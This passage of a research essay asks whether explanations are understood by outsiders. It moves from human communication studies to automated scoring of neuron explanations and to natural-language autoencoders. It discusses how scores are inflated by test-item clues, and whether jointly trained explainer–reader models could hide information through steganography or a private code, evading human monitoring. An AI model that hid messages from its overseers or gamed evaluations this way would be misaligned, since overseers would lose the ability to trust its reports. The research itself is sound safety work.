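Both columns average 60%, and the correlation between them is 0.32, about what Boyce and colleagues found. Suppose somebody uses the model to filter out bad descriptions, dropping any that it gets wrong more often than right. This removes the long account of the triangles, which most people could follow, and keeps "The monk again". People still average 60% on the three remaining descriptions, so the filtering hasn't helped. The model's average was a fair guide to how intelligible the set was as a whole, but it couldn't show which descriptions to keep, because that requires the model to fail on the same descriptions as people.

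In the real data, CLIP did better on shorter descriptions, probably because image captions are short. Extra length made no difference to people in one experiment and helped them slightly in the other. CLIP also did somewhat better on last-round descriptions than on first-round ones, though this result is uncertain (odds ratio 1.32, interval 0.94 to 1.83). A researcher who tested only CLIP could easily have misread these results as showing that a group's names stay as clear to outsiders as they were at the start, or even get clearer.

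The two did share some broad patterns. Descriptions were easier for both when the original players had understood them and when other players had said similar things. The model works as a rough computational comparison, which is how Boyce and colleagues treat it.

### What makes the outsider's task easy here

All of these experiments used tangrams. When a pair settles on "the ice skater", the name describes the picture, so a stranger can check it against what she sees. The invented words in Hawkins and colleagues' game, such as "niwa", didn't describe the pictures, so an outsider arriving in the last round would presumably have had to guess. Even when Clark and Edward Schaefer (1987) asked pairs to hide their meaning from someone listening in, overhearers could often identify the pictures.

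The stranger also had the possible answers in front of her. To interpret "monk", she only had to pick the most monk-like of 12 silhouettes, or of 20 in Catchpole's study. The new hire who reads "did a Marek" has to work out which repair it might have been without such a list, and a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of whether she could.

The shared histories were also short. The online games lasted six rounds, and Catchpole's describers went through each figure eight times, whereas the two technicians had spent six years on the same pumps. Outsiders' accuracy fell modestly over those rounds, but these studies cannot show whether it would level off or keep falling over months.

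These outsiders lacked the pair's history, but they knew the language of the descriptions well, and most would have pictured a skater or a monk much as the pair did. The 62% is therefore a score for readers who share the explainer's language and general knowledge, and a reader without these would probably do worse.

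## Can explainers tell when outsiders will not follow?

Strangers missed more than a third of the tangram names. If the describers had known which names strangers would miss, they could have reworded them, and nobody would have needed to recruit strangers. Likewise, a writer who can judge her own clarity doesn't need an outside reader to test her explanation. So it matters how well people can estimate how much of a message others will understand, and whether they can identify the parts others won't.

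The best-known evidence that explainers are bad at telling when outsiders will not follow is Elizabeth Newton's 1990 Stanford dissertation. "Tappers" chose a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tapped its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers greatly overestimated how many songs listeners would identify (Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues, 2012). The exact figures circulate mostly in popular retellings. According to *Tappers and Listeners*, tappers predicted that listeners would identify 50% of the songs, but listeners identified 2.5%. The Pastor's Workshop's page of the same title says 120 songs were tapped, so listeners identified about three.

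A tapper hears the melody in her head while she knocks, so it is easy to see where her error comes from. But the task is extreme, because no amount of care will get the melody across to the listener. We can therefore learn little about ordinary explanations from the size of the error.

The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber had named this kind of error the "curse of knowledge" in 1989. The term means that better-informed people fail to set aside what they know when they predict the judgments of less-informed people. Economic theory had assumed that they could. In the economists' experiments, people failed even when it was in their interest to succeed, and trading in a market cut the error by about half.

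### Speakers and the people who overhear them

A speaker, unlike a tapper, can try to make an ambiguous message clear. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly tested how well speakers judge whether they have been understood. In each of 40 pairs, a speaker read 16 ambiguous sentences aloud to a listener, trying to convey one meaning of each. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man could have the gun. The speakers knew that the sentences were ambiguous.

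According to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, the speakers believed that listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but listeners had understood only 61% of the time. Each sentence had two possible meanings, so guessing would have been right about half the time. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) reports that 80% of the speakers overestimated how often they were understood.

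Eleven points is a modest error, but it leaves open whether speakers knew which sentences had failed. Schonwald, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, gives two more figures, 46% and 12%. They fit the others only if speakers wrongly thought that 46% of the misunderstood sentences had worked, and that 12% of the understood ones had failed. On that reading, 100 sentences would divide up like this:

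| | Speaker thought it worked | Speaker thought it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Listener understood | 54 | 7 |
| Listener misunderstood | 18 | 21 |

When speakers thought a sentence had failed, they were right three quarters of the time. But they noticed only 21 of the 39 failures. At these rates, a writer who revised only the passages she was unsure of would leave nearly half of the unclear ones unchanged.

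Keysar and Henly then played recordings of the speakers to 37 other people, after telling them what each sentence was supposed to mean. These overhearers estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure. This suggests that the curse of knowledge does not fully explain the speakers' overestimates, because the overhearers also knew the intended meaning and did not overestimate.

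Keysar argues that the mental effort of speaking makes it harder to notice that a message is unclear. A speaker also knows which pauses and stresses she put in, so she expects them to help more than they do. In line with this, Schonwald reports that speakers overestimated more with sentences like the one about Angela, where a well-placed pause might help, than with sentences whose meaning depended on a word like "letter", where tone of voice can do little.

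A colleague who knows what an explanation is meant to convey, but didn't write it, may therefore judge its clarity better than the author. However, the overhearers' average doesn't settle this, because it would have been just as close to the true figure if they had doubted the right number of sentences but the wrong ones.

The presence of a listener may also matter. Nicolas Fay, Andrew Page and Crystal Serfaty found in 2010 that speakers overestimated their success when a listener was there but not when they read the sentences alone. This is mildly encouraging for written explanations, since people usually write alone, but Fay and colleagues tested reading aloud, not writing.

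### Friends and spouses

*The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people are better at judging how well they have been understood when the listener is someone they know well. Two pairs of friends or two married couples sat in a circle, facing away from one another. A speaker read out ten phrases, each with four possible meanings, and tried to convey one of the four by tone of voice. "What have you been up to?" could express interest, annoyance at someone's lateness, suspicion of an affair or a playful guess about a surprise party. The other three each chose a meaning, and the speaker then guessed how many of the ten each of them had got right.

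Everyone heard the same words at the same moment, so the game compares an insider with two outsiders on a single message. Among 60 students, speakers expected their friend to do much better than the strangers. Friends did only slightly better, and the difference could have been chance (p = 0.09). Among 24 couples, married for 14 years on average, spouses did not reliably beat strangers. Yet speakers rated their confidence at 6.3 out of 10 for their spouse and 5.0 for strangers. Listeners gave similar ratings, 6.2 and 5.2, and neither side's confidence was related to accuracy. With only 12 groups of couples, the experiment could easily have missed a small real advantage for spouses, but the speakers clearly overestimated whatever advantage there was.

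Another of their experiments suggests why. A director told a listener which objects to move in a grid, where some slots were visible only to the listener. When the director said "the mouse", meaning a computer mouse, the listener might also see a toy mouse that was hidden from the director. Listeners glanced at the hidden object about equally often whether the director was a friend (63%) or a stranger (65%). But they were slower to look away from it with a friend, and they moved the wrong object in 24% of trials, compared with 15% with a stranger. Savitsky and colleagues conclude that people start from their own point of view with everybody, but put less effort into correcting it with people they are close to.

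These results suggest that people are more careful with readers they think of as strangers. The technician who wrote "did a Marek" was probably picturing his colleague, and might have explained the repair properly if he had pictured a new hire reading the note.

Shared knowledge can also make a speaker use names that the partner never learned. In an experiment by Shali Wu and Keysar (2007), directors learned names for 24 new shapes. Some partners had learned 18 of the names together with the director, while others shared far fewer, and the directors knew roughly how much their partner knew. *Familiarity Can Muddle Communication*, in Live Science, reports that directors who shared more names with their partner relied more on names, while those who shared fewer described the shapes. The partners who knew more names asked for clarification twice as often, because they didn't always recognise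 the ones they heard. Wu and Keysar's explanation is that speakers go by how much they share with the partner overall instead of keeping track of each name, which works for most names but not for those the partner never learned.

Friends can still help each other when they choose their own words. Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss (1989) asked people to describe 30 abstract line drawings for a friend. Four weeks later, the same people tried to match descriptions to drawings. They made more correct matches with descriptions their friend had written for them than with those a stranger had written for somebody else. This could be because the friend had tailored the descriptions, or because people find a friend's way of seeing things easier to follow, even in descriptions meant for others. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would also need to test people on descriptions their friend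 had written for another person.

Savitsky's speakers had to read fixed phrases and could vary only their tone, which may be why friends gained so little in that experiment. A shared history probably helps most when the writer can refer to it.

### When the reader wrongly thinks she understood

In conversation, a speaker doesn't have to foresee every misunderstanding, because the listener can object. But the listener can object only after noticing the problem, and Keysar and Henly's listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood.

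Ren and colleagues found that familiarity can make this worse. They played people 12 recorded sentences in a language close to or distant from their own. A dialect from northern Jiangsu in China was the close language for Mandarin speakers and the distant one for Italians. Listeners first read a translation, so they knew what the words meant. They then chose the speaker's intention from four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, and said whether they thought they had chosen correctly. A later group of Spanish speakers did the same in their own language.

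| Listeners | Language heard | Correct | Thought they were correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Jiangsu dialect | 26.2% | 54.5% | 28.2 |
| Italian | Spanish | 39.8% | 80.1% | 40.3 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 41.6% | 89.5% | 47.8 |
| Mandarin-speaking | Spanish | 32.2% | 77.2% | 45.0 |
| Mandarin-speaking | Jiangsu dialect | 29.8% | 82.8% | 53.0 |

The Mandarin speakers did no better with the dialect than with Spanish, but they thought they had. The Italians did understand Spanish better than the dialect, but their belief in their success rose twice as much as their accuracy.

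Ren and colleagues' way of counting probably makes the differences in the last column too large. A listener who gives herself a 60% chance on every sentence should answer "yes" each time, and they would then count her as expecting to get all 12 right. This weakens the claim about how far people overestimate. It is less of a problem for the comparison between languages, because listeners also rated their confidence on a seven-point scale and gave higher ratings for the closer language. The objection doesn't apply to Savitsky's speakers, who guessed a total for each listener.

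The same thing happens in hospitals, between people with similar training. In a 2010 study by Vivian Chang and colleagues, interns going off duty handed their patients over to other interns. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not pick up what the departing intern considered the most important piece of information, yet the interns thought the handover had gone well.

When a reader says an explanation is clear, that is weak evidence that she has understood it, and weaker still if she shares the writer's background. It is safer to give her a task that requires understanding it.

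### Adjusting by too little

People do adapt to their audience. Isaacs and Clark (1987) had pairs arrange pictures of New York landmarks by talking about them, with some people who knew the city and others who did not. Partners worked out each other's level of expertise almost immediately and changed their wording to suit. Experts also taught novices the landmarks' proper names, which made the rest of the task quicker. The describers in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's tangram game likewise said more to newcomers.

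People who take turns at both roles provide more evidence of this. In *Do Speakers Avoid Ambiguities During Dialogue?*, partners alternated between giving and following instructions to move objects around a grid. They tended to copy the sentence form their partner had just used, which is easy for the speaker, but they also gave clearer instructions when the layout could have made the wording ambiguous. Having just followed instructions themselves may have reminded them what a listener needs.

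Adapting in this way may depend partly on practice. *Speakers' experiences and audience design* argues that speakers must first realise that they need different wording, then resist using short, familiar phrases. Describers in that experiment adjusted more the second time their partner changed than the first.

All this is compatible with overestimation, because people can adjust in the right direction and still not go far enough. A rough calculation shows by how much. A speaker always understands her own message, so if she made no allowance for the listener she would predict 100% success. The share of the necessary adjustment that she makes is then

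share = (100 − predicted success) / (100 − actual success)

Keysar and Henly's speakers predicted that listeners would understand them 72% of the time, but the actual figure was 61%. Relative to a baseline of perfect understanding, their predictions were 28 points lower when they should have been 39 points lower, so they made about 72% of the necessary adjustment. Newton's tappers predicted that listeners would identify 50% of the songs, but listeners identified only 2.5%. The tappers therefore adjusted by 50 points out of a necessary 97.5, or about half.

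Suppose a writer starts by assuming that readers will understand everything, then always corrects 70% of the way toward the true figure. If an insider will understand 90% of her explanation, she predicts 93% and is nearly right. If an outsider will understand 40%, she predicts 58%, which is 18 points too high. Her forecasts are therefore worse for the readers who most need help. The real share surely varies, and Savitsky's results suggest that people make less allowance for friends than for strangers. But a writer who has only checked her forecasts against close colleagues could reasonably think she was good at predicting what readers will understand.

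The people who adapted well could usually see or hear their partners, who could also reply. Someone writing an explanation for an unknown reader has neither advantage. We still lack good evidence on whether language models adapt their explanations enough for a stated audience, or can predict how much that audience will understand.

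## How does simulation scoring work, and can a score be high when the explanation does little?

Explainers judge their own clarity poorly, so a reader has to test the explanation. For explanations of AI models, that reader is usually another model, because there are too many explanations for people to test. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI established this approach in 2023 with GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons. Researchers still use the method, though far stronger models have replaced GPT-4, and they have found several ways an explanation can score well while doing little.

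### From activations to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has an activation at every token. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how OpenAI used these activations to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. The team ran 50,000 texts through the model and selected the 20 that most activated each neuron. GPT-4, as the explainer, saw those texts with their activations and wrote a short description, such as "mentions of pizza and related food items". GPT-4 was also the simulator, which received the description and some text without the activations and predicted the activation at each token.

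As Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, the simulator gives a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. If it gives 70% to 8 and 30% to 3, the prediction is 6.5.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the true and the predicted activations:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

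Here aᵢ is the true activation at token i, pᵢ is the predicted activation, and ā and p̄ are their averages. The sums run over every token in every test text. A score of 1 means the true and predicted activations rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds to food, and the whole test is the sentence "We ate pizza yesterday".

| Token | True activation | Predicted from the explanation | Guessed without it |
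|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ate | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| pizza | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| yesterday | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The true and predicted activations both average 3. The top of the fraction is 9 − 1 + 35 + 9 = 52 and the bottom is √(68 × 44) = 54.7, so the score is 52 / 54.7 = 0.95. Halving every prediction would leave the score at 0.95, because the correlation depends only on how closely the predictions rise and fall with the true activations.

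The last column shows the guess of someone who has no explanation and predicts that the neuron responds to every token except the pronoun. This guess scores 0.42. That is mostly luck with only four tokens, but it shows that a correlation well above zero need not come from the explanation.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations still scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for one layer of GPT-2 XL.

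OpenAI's team also ran a stricter test, in which they replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2's output changed. They compared this with the change when the activations were replaced with an average value. The test took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and read them, so it could in principle have used wording that only it could interpret. Atkinson and Feucht call this concern "steganography", which means hiding a message in innocent-looking text. They report that OpenAI's team checked for it by asking people which explanations they preferred, and that people preferred the ones with higher scores. This makes it unlikely that the explanations were written entirely in code, although preferring an explanation is easier than using it.

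Choi and colleagues later tied the simulator more closely to both the target model and the explainer. Their simulator was a copy of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on descriptions written by their explainer. They used it to pick the best of many candidate descriptions for each neuron, then trained new explainers on the winners. The resulting descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. The automated descriptions may well be better, but the comparison favours them because the simulator had learned from the explainer's style and then selected the descriptions used to train the new explainers.

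### Judging passages and marked words

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to give a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed cheaper tests that need only a yes or a no. In detection, a model reads the explanation and decides which of several passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. With Llama 70B as the reader, scoring 100,000 features would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by simulation.

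Paulo and colleagues also think a good explanation should separate text that activates a feature from text that does not, and that simulation tests this badly. EleutherAI, a research group whose members include Paulo, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, yet a simulator could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation. "Stop after don't" is too narrow, because it misses "won't". Detection and fuzzing both include examples that should be rejected, but if these come from random text, few will contain "stop", and the broad explanation will usually still score well.

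The mix of right and wrong answers also affects the score. In EleutherAI's fuzzing test, 50 of every 70 passages had correct marks, so a model that accepted everything would be right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct items accepted + share of wrong items rejected)

A model that accepts everything now gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

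Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations and compared the ratings with the automatic scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This agreement supports the automatic scores only if the people could have noticed errors that the models missed. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that earlier human studies showed raters only the inputs that activated a neuron most. In such a test, a person who sees "don't stop" ten times has no more reason than a model to reject the explanation "the word stop", even if the neuron responds only to the full phrase.

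### What the best scores missed

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, went looking for such errors. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-4 explanations with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron responded. They also collected text that did activate the neuron and checked whether it fitted the explanation. This gives two measures:

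precision = share of the text fitting the explanation that activates the neuron

recall = share of the text activating the neuron that fits the explanation

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues show how an explanation can be half wrong and still get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI scored explanations on ten texts, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the test can reveal the mistake only if a random text contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

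Part of the shortfall comes from a stricter standard. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response, while OpenAI had claimed only to account for the strongest activations, so weak responses to text the explanation doesn't cover would lower recall. The stricter standard doesn't account for the precision errors, which occur when a word that fits the explanation doesn't activate the neuron at all.

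The real explanations still did far better than ones that Huang and colleagues paired with neurons at random. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 for the real explanations and 0.00 for the random pairings.

The explanations were much worse at predicting how the neurons affect the model's output. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL continues with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, then giving them the activations they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues tried such swaps on several tasks, and on most of them, neurons chosen based on their explanations had no more effect than neurons chosen at random.

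Many of the explanations were also vague. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's collection contain the words "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or just pizza toppings. The simulator has to interpret the phrase. If the explainer and the simulator are the same model, they may interpret it the same way, which is one way a shared background could raise a score. Huang and colleagues did not test this possibility with a different simulator.

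Even an accurate explanation may describe something trivial. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, looked for features in a family of trained models and in versions of them with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing, yet in many settings its features got fuzzing scores similar to those of the trained model. The random model's features tended to respond to only one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to describe correctly. A high score for such a feature is fair, but it isn't evidence that the explanation describes anything the model learned.

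### Scoring well without the explanation

The readers in these tests at least had to interpret the explanation, whereas Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how well one could score by ignoring it. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores the results of fuzzing runs from several language models. Chen used 1,001 of these runs, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small.

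Neuronpedia cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so the ninth token was the peak in 91.3% of them and was nearly always marked. In the passages with wrong marks, the ninth token was almost never marked. The rule "answer yes if the ninth token has a mark" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which had read the explanations.

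Neuronpedia had not kept the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code, partly by inference. If the wrong marks had instead fallen at random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and no longer clearly beat the models. A rule that only counts marks does not depend on their positions. It scored 0.969, because passages with wrong marks had 3.6 marks on average and the others had 1.9.

These rules show what can be inferred from the test items, which may differ from how the models got their 0.838. For each of three models, the middle token pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 cases. The models answered 14 or 15 of these correctly, so they apparently were not relying on it. They tended to score higher on features where counting marks also worked well, but Chen leaves open whether they used the count.

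The order of the texts in OpenAI's simulation test gives a similar clue, because the files list each neuron's five most activating texts first. Predicting that the neuron responds throughout those five texts and nowhere else scored 0.227 on average over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 had not seen the order, so it could not have used it. But the result shows how much of a correlation can come from knowing which texts activate a neuron, without knowing which words matter.

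The pizza example shows why if we add a second sentence, "The train left late", to which the neuron does not respond at all. Someone who predicts 1 for every token in the first sentence and 0 for every token in the second scores 0.46 without singling out "pizza". A very vague explanation, such as "something to do with meals", might be enough to produce those predictions.

Chen then built cleaner test data for 49 features by cutting passages at random points, so that position no longer gave the answer away. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it got the right explanations, and 0.013 after Chen shuffled the explanations among the features. Most of the 0.331 came from telling tokens apart within a passage. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored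 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. On this data, then, the explanations did nearly all the work. (These figures are correlations and cannot be compared with the fuzzing accuracies.)

Shuffling is a good control because it keeps the length and style of the explanations and changes only which feature they belong to. It can also exaggerate what the explanations are worth, since a wrong explanation may mislead a reader who would have done better with none. Another of Chen's experiments shows how large the difference can be. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's original passages, and tested it on features it had not seen:

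| Training and test | Score | Apparent value of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the right explanations | 0.526 | |
| Same model, tested with shuffled explanations | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Model trained and tested with no explanations | 0.438 | 0.09 |

The last row is the fairer baseline because its model had learned to work without explanations, whereas the model in the first two rows had learned to rely on them and had no good way to handle a wrong one. On these passages, the model without explanations did 83% as well.

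*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses this kind of baseline. It trains two simulators on the same training set, one with explanations and one without. The plain gain is enough when the simulator isn't trained, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), also by Hong and Roth, reports only that gain. It found that having a language model rewrite explanations more fluently did not necessarily make them more useful.

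### When the reader can do the task itself

Simulators can also predict what a whole model will answer, and here they may not need an explanation because they can work out the answer themselves. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, tested explanations of models that sort text into classes, for example by matching short biographies to professions. The simulator first got a description of the task, in some versions with the concepts that the target model associated with each class. It then saw examples of the target model's answers, and finally had to predict the answers for new texts, without explanations. Its score was the share it got right:

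score = (number of texts where the simulator's answer equals the target model's answer) / (number of texts)

When the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, could see the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. Explanations clearly helped once they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0".

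Poché and colleagues (2026) examined the shortcut with newer simulators and more kinds of explanation. When the simulators were given the real class names, most explanations helped only a little, and the simulators often gave the same answers with or without them. Sometimes the content of the explanation made no difference. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked the dentist class to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another method offered "scholarship" and "professor" as signs that somebody was not a dentist, and it had the same average score as the first, 0.712.

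Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the target model generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

Without an explanation, a simulator can score well partly by solving the task correctly and partly by making the same mistakes as the target model. Poché and colleagues chose the test texts so that the target model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Out of 100 texts, a simulator that always gave the correct class would match the target model on 50. Some simulators passed 70 without any explanation, so they must have matched it on at least 20 of its 50 mistakes. Some of those texts are probably ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so that any competent reader would give the same "wrong" answer. The simulators may also share errors with the target model because they learned from similar text.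 In that case, a shared background between the reader and the target model would raise the score even without an explanation.

Poché and colleagues don't claim that the simulators ignored the explanations, which may have had little to add. One of the four simulators, Llama-3.1-8B, did not show the gains. None of the four had more than 15 billion parameters or reasoned before answering. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at the task itself.

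Hiding the class names creates a different problem. Poché and colleagues tested a made-up explanation that only named the class, giving "surgeon" as the concept for "Class_0". It contained no information about how the target model decides, but under hidden names it scored higher than every real method they tested. Once the simulator knew what "Class_0" stood for, it could again classify the texts itself. Removing the word "surgeon" from explanations would not fully solve this, because "scalpel" or "operating theatre" reveals the class just as well. They recommend testing a deliberately uninformative explanation of this kind alongside the real ones, to measure how much of the score can come from leaked names.

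### Which part of a score could be private

None of these inflated scores required a private convention. Anyone can count marks, and any reader who knows what surgeons do can use a leaked class name. But the raw score looks the same whether it comes from a clue in the test or from wording that only one reader understands. Telling them apart takes the same reader without the explanation, and an outsider with it:

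| What raises the score | Does the reader score well without the explanation? | Does an outsider gain from the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Clues in the test items | Yes | Little, if the outsider finds the same clues |
| The reader's own knowledge of the task | Yes | Yes, if the outsider lacks that knowledge and the explanation supplies it |
| Leaked class names | No | Yes, if the outsider can do the task |
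| The ordinary meaning of the explanation | No | Yes |
| A private convention | No | No |

Subtracting each reader's no-explanation baseline corrects for the problems in the first two rows. It does not correct for leaked names, and a comparison with an outsider will not expose them either, so they need their own control. No baseline will reveal errors like the one about "2001", because the test has no items on which those errors could lead a reader to a wrong answer.

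A fair baseline depends on whether the reader has been able to learn from the test data. The language models on Neuronpedia were not trained on the fuzzing items and seem to have missed the middle-token clue. A reader trained on thousands of such items would probably find it, as Chen's small model suggests, so a trained reader should be compared with one trained just as long without explanations.

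The insider and the outsider also need to be tested on the same passages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored features in two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features. When they drew a new random set of example passages, the reliability of simulation scores was about zero, so a feature that ranked high on one set was no more likely to rank high on the next. Two readers tested on different passages could therefore easily appear to disagree when only the passages differed.

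Rewording the explanations mattered far less. Across paraphrases, the reliability of simulation scores was 0.86 for one model and 0.93 for the other, so the simulator is unlikely to have depended on exact phrases. Fuzzing scores did change with the wording, with reliabilities of 0.24 and 0.27, but they were unstable under every other change too. The explainer and simulator could still share an understanding of what "related food items" covers, since that would survive rewording. But the stable simulation scores are evidence against a code in the words themselves, at least for simulators that weren't trained together with the explainer.

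## Do an explainer and a reader trained together develop a private code?

The explainer and reader in a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) have ample opportunity to develop a private code. Training rewards the explainer when the reader does well and adapts the reader to whatever the explainer writes. The pairs of players who gave meanings to invented words such as "niwa" learned in much the same way. An NLA's explanations are in English, though, and are meant for people to read. Anthropic has already used such explanations in safety audits of new Claude models.

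### How the pair learns

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the explainer the verbalizer and the reader the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target model. The target model reads some text, and the researchers take its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through. They scale the activation and put it into the verbalizer's prompt where the numbers for a single word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages about the activation. The reconstructor, which stops at the layer the activation came from, works only from those passages.

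Training tries to make the following loss small:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The reconstruction score compares this loss with what a lazy reconstructor would get by always guessing the average activation:

reconstruction score = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average)

If always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.80 and the pair's loss is 0.24, the score is 0.70, and researchers say the pair explains 70% of the variance.

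The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves its output closer to the original activation. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. In the open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones from which the reconstructor best recovered that activation. Both models update on the same batch of text, so each adapts to the other while both are changing.

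The pair can't start joint training right away, because the verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations at the end of the snippets, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which joint training raises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

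During joint training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start. For each next token, the penalty is

KL = Σ p(w) × log[p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the probability the verbalizer now gives to token w, and q(w) is the probability it gave after the warm start. Suppose that it used to give "forest" and "market" 50% each and now gives "market" 90%. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.37. If it instead gives 90% to a scrap of gibberish that used to have a probability of 0.01%, the penalty is about 8. The penalty therefore makes gibberish expensive, but a fluent falsehood can be cheap.

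The loss itself does not require the text to be true or readable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. Suppose a target model is given only stories set in a forest or in a market. One verbalizer writes "forest" for the forest stories and "market" for the market ones. Another swaps the two words, and its reconstructor has learned to turn "market" back into the forest activation. Both pairs can reach a loss of zero, so training does not favor the first, even though a person reading the second pair's explanations would get the setting wrong every time.

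### Looking for a code in the wording

Unreadable codes can appear in practice. In early experiments without the warm start, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose. They did not see this in later runs, but they think enough further training would probably bring it back.

To look for less obvious codes, they altered explanations and measured how much worse the reconstructor did. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French made the reconstructor only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow over training. If the pair had hidden information in particular word choices, a French translation should have destroyed most of it. Summarising the text in two or three sentences or removing its contradictions had a much larger effect, but these changes also remove information that any reader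 could have used.

Another of their experiments supports the same interpretation. At the end of the first line of a couplet about a carrot, the explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". People chose these edits for their ordinary English meaning, so the reconstructor must have used roughly the ordinary meanings of at least those words.

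Anthropic also released NLAs for several open models, which lets outsiders repeat the tests. Dingeto altered explanations from the one for Qwen2.5-7B and found the same pattern:

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Blank out function words such as "the" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Blank out content words | 4% |

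Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a released NLA for the same model and had expected to find a private dialect. Another model rewrote 60 explanations while keeping their meaning, and Denamganaï measured how far this moved the rebuilt activation. On a scale where 100% is the effect of substituting an explanation of a different conversation, the median rewrite scored 2.1% and shuffling the words scored 15.2%. Denamganaï takes this to mean that whatever convention the pair shares lies in word order. But shuffled English is harder for any reader to understand, so the shuffling result is weak evidence of a convention specific to the pair.

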